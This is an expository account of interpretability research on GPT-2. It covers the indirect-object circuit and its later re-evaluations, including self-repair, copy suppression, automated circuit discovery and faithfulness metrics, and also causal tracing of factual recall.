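These pieces describe what happens in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is at position 2, "John" is at positions 4 and 10, and the last token is at position 14.

1. At position 5, "went", the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to position 4 and record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At position 10, Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 use the record at position 5 and attend there. Together they write into position 10 that "John" has occurred before, with information about where.
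3. At position 14, S-Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to position 10. They copy both signals into the stream at the end of the prompt.
4. Name Movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 compute their queries at position 14 from that stream. The two signals reduce their attention to "John", so most of what remains on the names goes to "Mary".
5. The Name Movers copy "Mary" into the stream at position 14 and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 partly offset this by lowering the logit of "Mary", but "Mary" still comes out ahead of "John".

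The heads in steps 2 and 3 move information about a location instead of the answer. Heads copy "Mary" directly from position 2 to position 14 in the last steps, once the query can select it.

### What the position signal refers to

Wang and colleagues didn't know how the model represents the position of S1, but they expected the signal to encode mainly the distance between S1 and S2. Patching in S-Inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two mentions, changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. This ruled out absolute position as the main cue but did not test distance.

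In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) removed the sparse-autoencoder features of attention layer 5 one at a time on indirect-object prompts. Removing any of three features noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens that had first appeared just before or just after the word "and". This suggested that the signal encodes which side of "and" the subject's name is on.

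They tested this without the autoencoder by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2. One set of donor prompts had new names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Patching from these prompts preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference, on a scale where zero-ablating the same outputs counts as 0. Patching from a second set, which changed only "and" to "alongside", preserved 43 per cent.

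The result is strong evidence against distance as the main cue. It is weaker evidence for Kissane and colleagues' claim that the side of "and" is the *only* cue, since 43 per cent still survives without the word, which is a lot. Li and Janson also found that zero ablation can itself cause damage, which would inflate both percentages.

The word "and" may also explain why induction heads are useful here. They normally predict repeats, but these sentences are unlikely to repeat "John went" or "John and". Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced sparse features through the model for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". At the second "John", an induction feature raised the logit of "and", because "and" had followed the first "John". This prediction is wrong, but it indicates that the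 first "John" came before "and". At the end of the prompt, later features used this information to retrieve "Mary", the name after "and".

The same method fails when the names are in the other order, because "Mary" then comes before "and". The repeated "John" suppressed the feature for retrieving the name after "and", and the Name Movers instead found "Mary" through a feature that marks people or objects likely to be the main topic of a text. Ge and colleagues report that the model uses the same heads for both prompts but completely different features. An average over both orders, such as the one behind the table above, would hide that difference.

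They call their interpretation of the features non-rigorous, and it is based on one pair of prompts. Their list of heads also matches the earlier circuit less closely than they suggest. It includes 7.6 as an S-Inhibition head and 3.2 and 4.1 as previous-token heads, but Wang and colleagues did not put any of these heads in those classes. It also omits 7.9 and 8.6. The explanation of induction through "and" fits the experiments of Kissane and colleagues well, but there is much less evidence for the account of the topic feature.

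### Finding the signals without a second prompt

Patching needs a well-chosen partner for each prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for what heads pass to one another using only the original prompt and the weights. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simpler ones, to each head's query-key matrix. Leaving out biases, the attention score of position $i$ for position $j$ becomes a sum of 64 terms:

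$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

A term is large and positive only when the stream at $i$ has a large component along the direction $u_k$ and the stream at $j$ has a large component of the same sign along its partner $v_k$. Franco and Crovella treated the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. For example, if the terms were 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −1.2, the last four would add up to −0.4 and count as noise. The remaining 6 and 3 add up to 9, close to the total of 8.6 for all six terms.

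In GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts, 20 or fewer terms were usually enough, and often two or three were. Which terms mattered depended on the prompt. After identifying the relevant directions for a head, Franco and Crovella could measure how much each earlier head had written along them. The links they found generally led back to heads already known to work together on the task, and also revealed redundant routes between them.

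The method ignores MLPs and attention to the first token, and it was applied only where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token. But it shows that the signal from one head to another can occupy a few directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream, which helps explain how so many heads can share it.

### A feature that correlates with failure

Sparse features can also mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared the features active in successful and failed runs of GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts. Of the 24,576 features at the input to layer 8, the one most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost exclusively when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, but on only 19 of the other 255.

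When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, which doesn't support the explanation that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. Across five different random samples of prompts, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed high, at 75 to 93 per cent, but this feature ranked first only once. The next nine features on the original list were almost as strongly associated with failure, so several of them probably register the same word. In that case, removing one would leave most of the information in place.

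The failures may have little to do with the circuit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a run as successful only if the first word the model produced was the recipient's name, and the model scored 79.7 per cent. They describe this as in line with Wang and colleagues, but the earlier 99.3 per cent measures how often the model ranked the recipient's name above the other name. After "gave the keys to", a likely continuation is "the", as in "the keys to the car". A run that produced "the" would count as a failure even if the model ranked "Mary" far above "John".

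### The two signals as a causal model

Wang and colleagues had shown that the four S-Inhibition heads together carry two signals, but not which part of their output carries which. *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, turned this into a test. It defines a small causal model, in effect a short program, with one variable for the subject's name and one for its position. The program checks whether each variable matches the prompt, sets the corresponding signal to 1 or −1, and computes

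$$\text{logit difference} = 0.048 + 2.005\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

The coefficients come from a new fit on the benchmark's own prompts. Position again has more than twice the effect of the name. The program predicts 2.82 for an unaltered prompt, 1.29 with only the name inverted, −1.19 with only the position inverted, and −2.73 with both inverted.

Researchers test a proposed location for the position signal by replacing only that part of the heads' output with its value from a prompt where the position differs. If the location is right, GPT-2's logit difference should move to about −1.19 and the token signal should not change. The score is the mean squared error between the program's prediction and GPT-2's logit difference, so lower is better.

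The simplest proposal assigns each signal to whole heads. In the benchmark's search over every combination, the best assignment put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with an error of 2.45, and the name in head 8.10, with an error of 2.82. Putting the name in 7.9 and position in 7.3, 8.6 and 8.10 works almost as well, with errors of 2.80 for the name and 2.52 for position, a total only 0.05 higher. The results therefore give little reason to single out 8.10 as the head for the name.

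Splitting the signals within heads worked better. Distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the heads' output behave like a given variable, reached squared errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. *MIB* takes this as evidence that the two signals can be separated, which seems right. However, a squared error of about 2.1 means that predictions are typically off by about 1.4 logits, while inverting the name should change the logit difference by only 1.5. Part of this error is unavoidable because the program gives the same prediction for every prompt, while GPT-2's preference varies between sentences. Still, the program describes the average much better than single prompts.

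The benchmark was open to other researchers who wanted to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams in a community competition submitted methods for finding circuits, but nobody submitted one for locating the two indirect-object signals.

### What the original study left open

Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2, but explained little about how these heads pick it out from all the tokens before END, beyond identifying a few heads that influence their keys. They also did not check in the weights whether the Duplicate Token heads really match identical tokens and copy information about position. They say they omitted both analyses for lack of time.

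The circuit's largest gap is that it leaves out the MLPs. Mean-ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the subject's name. The first MLP processes each position before most heads run, and the copy test for the Name Movers used the residual stream after this MLP. It may therefore help represent the name, though Wang and colleagues did not establish this.

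Ablating any one of the other 11 MLPs had little effect, but ablating all 11 together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group. The experiments do not show whether they do something specific to the task or just keep the residual stream in a state that later heads can use. When Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads as a circuit, they left every MLP running.

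"Interpretability in the Wild" also includes a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads affect the logits directly, but some of them don't attend to either name.

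## Testing whether the indirect-object circuit is the right one

A circuit is a proposal about how a model does a task. It can give the right answers and still be wrong, because it may leave out heads that the model uses or include heads that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their 26 heads for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers have added harder tests, and the circuit fails some of them.

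### The three criteria

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, and let $F(C)$ be the average when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other head outputs its mean over three-name prompts. Let $M\setminus K$ and $C\setminus K$ be the model and the circuit without a set of heads $K$.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit.
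- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))|$ is large.

The second and third criteria are easiest to justify with an invented model in which two identical chains of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$, are joined by OR. The logit difference is 3 if either chain works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit, since $F(C_1)=F(M)=3$, but has missed half of the mechanism. Removing $K=C_1$ from both the model and the circuit exposes the mistake, because the model still scores 3 with $C_2$ intact, while the circuit is now empty and scores 0.

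The correct circuit contains both chains. Removing one head $v$ from $C_1$ doesn't change the score, because $C_2$ still works, so this removal alone can't show that $v$ is needed. If the researcher first removes $K=C_2$, removing $v$ as well lowers the score from 3 to 0. The minimality test therefore lets the researcher choose $K$.

The 26-head circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, coming within 0.46 of the full 3.56. Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues removed random subsets and whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, and the gaps between the two were small. They then built subsets greedily, adding whichever head widened the gap most, and reached an incompleteness score of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. The greedily built subsets mixed heads from several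 classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

Every head passed the minimality test, but the test was lenient. It required a change of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, and $K$ was chosen to suit each head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads. It had half as many heads as the full circuit but a smaller faithfulness gap, only 0.1, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the wrong circuit. Removing heads at random or by class showed that the naive circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits.

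### Heads that take over when others are missing

GPT-2 small resembled the OR example. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated path patching with the Name Movers ablated and selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer.

These Backup Name Movers behave differently from one another in an unaltered model. Four resemble the Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one copies the subject's name from S1, and one copies it from S2. Some have other uses too. Head 10.2 helps copy numbers and complete web addresses, and head 11.2 attends from a comma to the place name before it.

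This kind of compensation, now called self-repair, makes ablation an unreliable measure of a head's importance. A researcher who only removed the Name Movers and checked the score would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues found them because path patching measured each head's direct effect on the logits.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text, across several families of models. They compared a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit after resample ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3:

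$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes even raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the repair doesn't involve any component taking over. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that depends on the stream's size. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the stream longer, so without it the scale drops to a smaller value $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except the normalisation,

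$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, although no other component has changed its output. On the tokens where heads mattered most, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. (Elsewhere they give 30 per cent as a share of the *repair*, which is a different quantity, and they treat the number as a rough guide.)

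Some MLP neurons contribute in another way, by normally cancelling part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Real backup heads exist too. Rushing and Nanda report that the Backup Name Movers sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. They also start moving names in the indirect-object task if they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. One explanation is that an earlier head, after performing a task, leaves a signal in the stream that keeps later heads from repeating it. This explanation can't apply to all heads, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

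Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit analysis can still partly work despite self-repair, because the goal is only to identify which heads belong in the circuit. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't hide them. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text but less reassuring for the indirect-object task, where the repair was almost complete.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

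Wang and colleagues had speculated that the Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, help the model hedge. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific job:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. The prediction enters the head's query at "and", and the head attends back to "love".
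3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token's own logit among the ten that the head lowers most. For 95.7 per cent, a query built from the prediction of a token matches that token's key better than any other key.

McDougall and colleagues then kept the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. This stripped-down head reproduced 76.9 per cent of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions. The account leaves out when the head will suppress a token and how strongly, but few descriptions of a head have passed a test on such varied text.

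In an indirect-object sentence, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the text, so head 10.7 suppresses it and makes the right answer less likely. The head isn't specialised for this task, because it suppresses predictions that repeat earlier words in all kinds of text.

Copy suppression also explains 39 per cent of the self-repair. Removing the Name Movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend less to "Mary" and stop pushing its logit down. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the Name Movers are no longer copying it. The cause of this change is still unclear, because deleting the predicted name's direction from the Name Movers' output made little difference to most backup heads.

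Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads exist because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But dropout can't fully explain self-repair, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in the same family.

### Automated searches

Path patching by hand is slow and depends on the researcher's judgment about what to test next. Automated methods search over edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a count of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small.

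ACDC, the best-known early method, considers the edges one at a time. It replaces what passes along an edge with the activation from another prompt, and deletes the edge for good if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching avoids running the model separately for each edge by estimating the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect of edge } (u,v) \approx (z_u^{*}-z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v m$$

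Here $z_u$ is the output of the sending component on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the other prompt, and $\nabla_v m$ is the rate at which the measure $m$, such as the logit difference, changes with the input to the receiving component. If the output changes by 2 along some direction and the gradient along that direction is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is poor where $m$ is a strongly curved function of that input, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

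These methods often ignore token position, which Wang and colleagues had specified for every head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows how this distorts the ranking of edges. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total effect near zero, and an edge with small effects everywhere can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the indirect-object task, preventing the cancellation changed 17 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, whereas repeating the same method on different samples of prompts changed only 4 per cent.

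Automated searches also show that the circuit's size depends on how much faithfulness is required. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small further on web text and applied EAP-IG. About 500 edges were enough for 70 per cent faithfulness and 1,000 for 85 per cent, but 90 per cent took up to 4,000 and 95 per cent up to 16,000, half of the model's edges. A version trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its embeddings needed 2,000 edges or fewer to reach 95 per cent. The task therefore does not require the many minor connections found in the first model.

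### What counts as an error

A good circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, but the number of mistakes depends on how answers are scored. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and measured 99.3 per cent accuracy. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the first word generated to be the recipient's name and measured 79.7 per cent. Elimadi used the two-name rule on 1,000 other prompts and measured 99.7 per cent for the original model.

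The stricter rule gave between 79.7 and 85.7 per cent over five random samples of prompts, so sampling doesn't explain the gap. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report what the model wrote instead of the right name, so their figure doesn't show how often it named the wrong person.

### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Using the two-name rule, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that the model made 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. They then measured how often each circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for the model's right choices and its errors. The separation matters because a rule that always chose the recipient would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

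The table gives the percentage of the model's choices that each circuit matched. Edge Pruning is a method that learns which connections to switch off.

| Circuit | Size | Right choices, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Right choices, resampling | Errors, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
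| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

Because there are only two possible answers, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit is therefore correct on about 85 per cent of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. It does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The automated circuits have the same problem, even though Zhang and colleagues ran all three methods to match the model's whole output, including its mistakes.

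The model might simply have made its errors by such small margins that any small disturbance would flip them. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct choice that the model had made by a similar margin. The 26-head circuit matched 94.9 per cent of these correct choices and 14.8 per cent of the errors. Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised the match on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered the match on correct choices from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

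Restoring missing parts worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a position outside the original circuit and added 63 of them. On 26,000 new prompts, where the model made 225 errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors, up from 14.2, while agreement on right choices fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors. Adding a constant in favour of the subject's name, with the same drop in agreement on right choices, reproduced 20.4 per cent.

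The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right choices. Because right choices are so common, overall agreement with the model barely changed, and an average score would hardly have shown the improvement on errors. The extended circuit was also more than three times as large as the original.

The new parts explain some of the mistakes. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". Several added heads carry information about the object, here "bone", and this information changes the output of the S-Inhibition heads. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with its value for "snack", the extended circuit chose the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

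A second group of added heads, in the first layer, changes the keys at the recipient's name. This makes the Name Movers retrieve the name less and the Negative Name Movers retrieve it more. Patching those keys alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These results partly support the original circuit. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the altered signal from the S-Inhibition heads into the Name Movers' queries in the 26-head circuit, the circuit reproduced the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. The known heads handle both the right and the wrong answers, but the 2022 circuit lacked some of the information that reaches them.

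### Other wordings of the same task

A circuit found on one set of sentences may not work on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks, such as indirect-object sentences with three people instead of two, or with letters in place of names. They ran EAP-IG on each variant, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and tested each circuit on the other variants.

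In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of indirect-object variants transferred in only one direction, and one transferred in neither. Across all four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither.

A circuit "fails" on a variant here if it does worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so a failure may be only a modest loss. Choosing among three people is also arguably a harder task, not a rewording. If the harder variant needs everything the easier one does and more, we would expect its circuit to work on the easier variant but not the reverse. Still, a circuit found using Wang and colleagues' templates clearly can't represent how the model handles every sentence about giving.

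Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can contain two unrelated mechanisms. They extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as separate circuits for each task. But the addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than an empty circuit. The standard indirect-object prompts might contain a similar hidden mixture, since Ge and colleagues found that the model seems to use different features for the two orders of the names, even where it uses the same heads.

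### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose among candidate circuits, so its rankings matter as much as its values. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if these measures ranked the two circuits differently.

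The researchers made variants of a 963-edge version of the published indirect-object circuit by swapping edges at random. Faithfulness scores misranked 6.1 per cent of the pairs of variants under resampling and 24.7 per cent under mean ablation, the method Wang and colleagues had used. In the pairs misranked under mean ablation, the circuit with the higher score matched the model's answers 6.3 percentage points less often on average. Even under resampling, faithfulness scores misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits from four automated methods, on this task and three others.

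Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations. Components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and during the test that input comes from other prompts or from averages. A circuit may score well because it tolerates these unnatural inputs. For 100 misranked pairs of circuits, they restored some of the model's real activations to both circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a selection of activations that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that such a selection usually exists, but doesn't show that most selections would work.

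This criticism is limited because Geng and colleagues define the better circuit by its answers under resampling, which is itself an ablation, so their standard is subject to the problem they describe. Many of the losses are also tiny. In the cases where resampling wrongly ranked a variant above the published indirect-object circuit, the average loss was 0.33 percentage points. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, that is one answer out of 300.

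In this comparison, the published circuit gave the model's answer 99.0 per cent of the time, while automated circuits of the same size averaged 85.6 to 98.1 per cent. But 100 prompts would contain about one model error, so this result provides almost no evidence about whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

### Predictions and retraining

Some of the best evidence for the circuit doesn't depend on how well it runs in isolation. If GPT-2 small finds the recipient by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the recipient's name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this with three-sentence prompts. In one, John and Mary go to a store, the second sentence says that Mary enjoyed her day, and the third stops just before naming the person John gives milk to. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject's name 23.4 per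 cent of the time, up from 0.7. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the model preferred that name only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the added length wasn't the cause.

The prediction was right about the direction, but GPT-2 small still preferred the recipient in more than three quarters of these prompts. A model that only discarded repeated names would have had no name left to choose. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account doesn't cover. They also concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

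Further training offers another test, because it can change any weight in the model. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences for up to 100 passes through the data. The logit difference rose to 6.3 after one pass and 26.8 after 100. The increase came mostly from strengthening heads already in the circuit and adding others that do the same jobs. Backup head 10.10, for example, became a regular Name Mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes. Training strengthened even the Negative Name Movers.

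The circuits that Chhabra and colleagues found in these retrained models kept 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of the logit difference, compared with 87 per cent in the original model. Because they searched with the methods and head classes of the 2022 study, they were more likely to find the same kinds of head. They also trained the model on sentences that ended in a random name instead of the recipient's. After this training, the Name Movers could no longer copy the recipient's name, but a few passes of training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

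## Causal tracing of factual recall

The indirect-object circuit copies a name from the prompt, but a fact such as the location of the Space Needle has to come from the model's weights. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for the parts of GPT-2 XL that supply such facts. They damaged the model's input about the subject until the model could no longer give the right answer, then put back undamaged internal states to see which ones restored the answer.

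### The three runs

The method needs a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and its correct next word $o$, here "Seattle".

1. Clean run: run the prompt normally. Store the residual stream $h_i^{(l)}$ at every position $i$ and layer $l$, and record the probability $P[o]$ of the correct word.
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name, then run the rest of the model as usual. Record the new probability, $P_*[o]$.
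3. Restored run: corrupt the subject again, but overwrite the stream at one position and one layer with its clean value. Let everything after that point recompute, and record $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$.
4. Repeat the third run for every position and layer.

The noise comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten samples of noise for each prompt. They then computed two quantities:

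$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE}_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much probability the correct word loses when noise hides the subject. The indirect effect (IE) is how much of that probability returns when one clean state is restored.

In the invented example below, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50.

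| Restored state | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Space", layer 15 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Last token of "Needle", layer 15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "in", layer 15 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| "downtown", last layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The result in the last row is guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. The indirect effects add up to more than the total effect, so they aren't shares of it. The state at "Needle" affects the prediction by changing the state at "downtown", so the same recovery is counted in both indirect effects.

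Restoring a state tests whether it is enough to recover the answer, while ablating it tests whether the model needs it. If two positions each carried the whole fact, restoring either one would recover the answer, but removing only one from an uncorrupted run would not change the answer.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct word's probability averaged 27.0 per cent in the clean runs and 8.47 per cent in the corrupted runs. The researchers report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

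Two groups of states had large indirect effects, which Meng and colleagues call the late site and the early site. The late site is at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, just before the model produces its answer. The early site, which was a surprise, is in the middle layers at the last token of the *subject*, several words before the answer. The average indirect effect there peaked at layer 15 (layers are numbered 0 to 47) at 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect.

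A residual stream holds everything earlier layers have written, so a strong effect at layer 15 doesn't show which components produced it. The researchers therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer of either type had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token, where restoring ten attention layers centred on layer 32 raised the correct word's probability to 16.5 per cent, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

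The contrast between 6.6 and 1.6 is the main evidence that MLPs are responsible for the effect at the early site. Both figures are for groups of ten layers, more than a fifth of the model, so they provide little evidence about any single MLP.

### Severing the MLPs

A clean state at the subject's last token could help in two ways. Later MLPs at that position might use it to look up the fact, or the state might already contain the fact for attention heads to copy. To distinguish these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored the state as before but held the outputs of the MLPs at that position at their values from the corrupted run, which they call severing the MLPs.

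Suppose restoring the state at layer 5 normally raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.10 to 0.35, but only to 0.12 with the MLPs frozen. The layer 5 state depends on later MLPs for most of its effect. If restoring the state at layer 25 gives 0.30 normally and 0.28 with the MLPs frozen, the useful information is already in the residual stream by layer 25.

In GPT-2 XL, on average, states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the MLPs were severed, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing the attention layers produced no such gap. So MLPs somewhere in the middle layers turn a representation of the subject into something the rest of the model can use to answer.

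### The localised-storage hypothesis

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts. At the last token of a subject's name, each of these MLPs receives a vector encoding the subject and adds stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt.

The hypothesis locates a fact in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. The researchers also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well. Tracing can't test this because it changes activations, not weights, so they edited the weights with a method called ROME.

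In some of the paper's examples, the last token of the subject's name wasn't decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and attention at "Media" also seemed to pass the information on. The word "Electric" mattered little for predicting the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. The prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame". The prediction that a musician played the piano apparently came from the word "performing" in the prompt, and no part of the musician's name was decisive.

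Some of these exceptions make sense. "Windows" is enough to identify Microsoft, so the model can recall the fact before the end of the name. But the title "Madame" doesn't identify anyone. A model that answers from it is making a plausible guess about French aristocrats, and the tracing procedure counts a correct guess as a recalled fact.

The average pattern was fairly stable across models and kinds of noise. Meng and colleagues found the early MLP site in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although its layers varied. Attention in the first layers at the subject's last token was more prominent in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Noise matched to the distribution of embeddings gave similar results to the standard noise, and so did corrupting one extra token after the subject. Noise a third as strong barely reduced the model's ability to recall the answer, so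 there was little to restore.

### Noise compared with a swapped subject

All those checks used noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapping in a similar subject that has the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time on the subject's last token.

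With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as in the original study, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. The gap remained whether the effect was measured by probability or logit difference.

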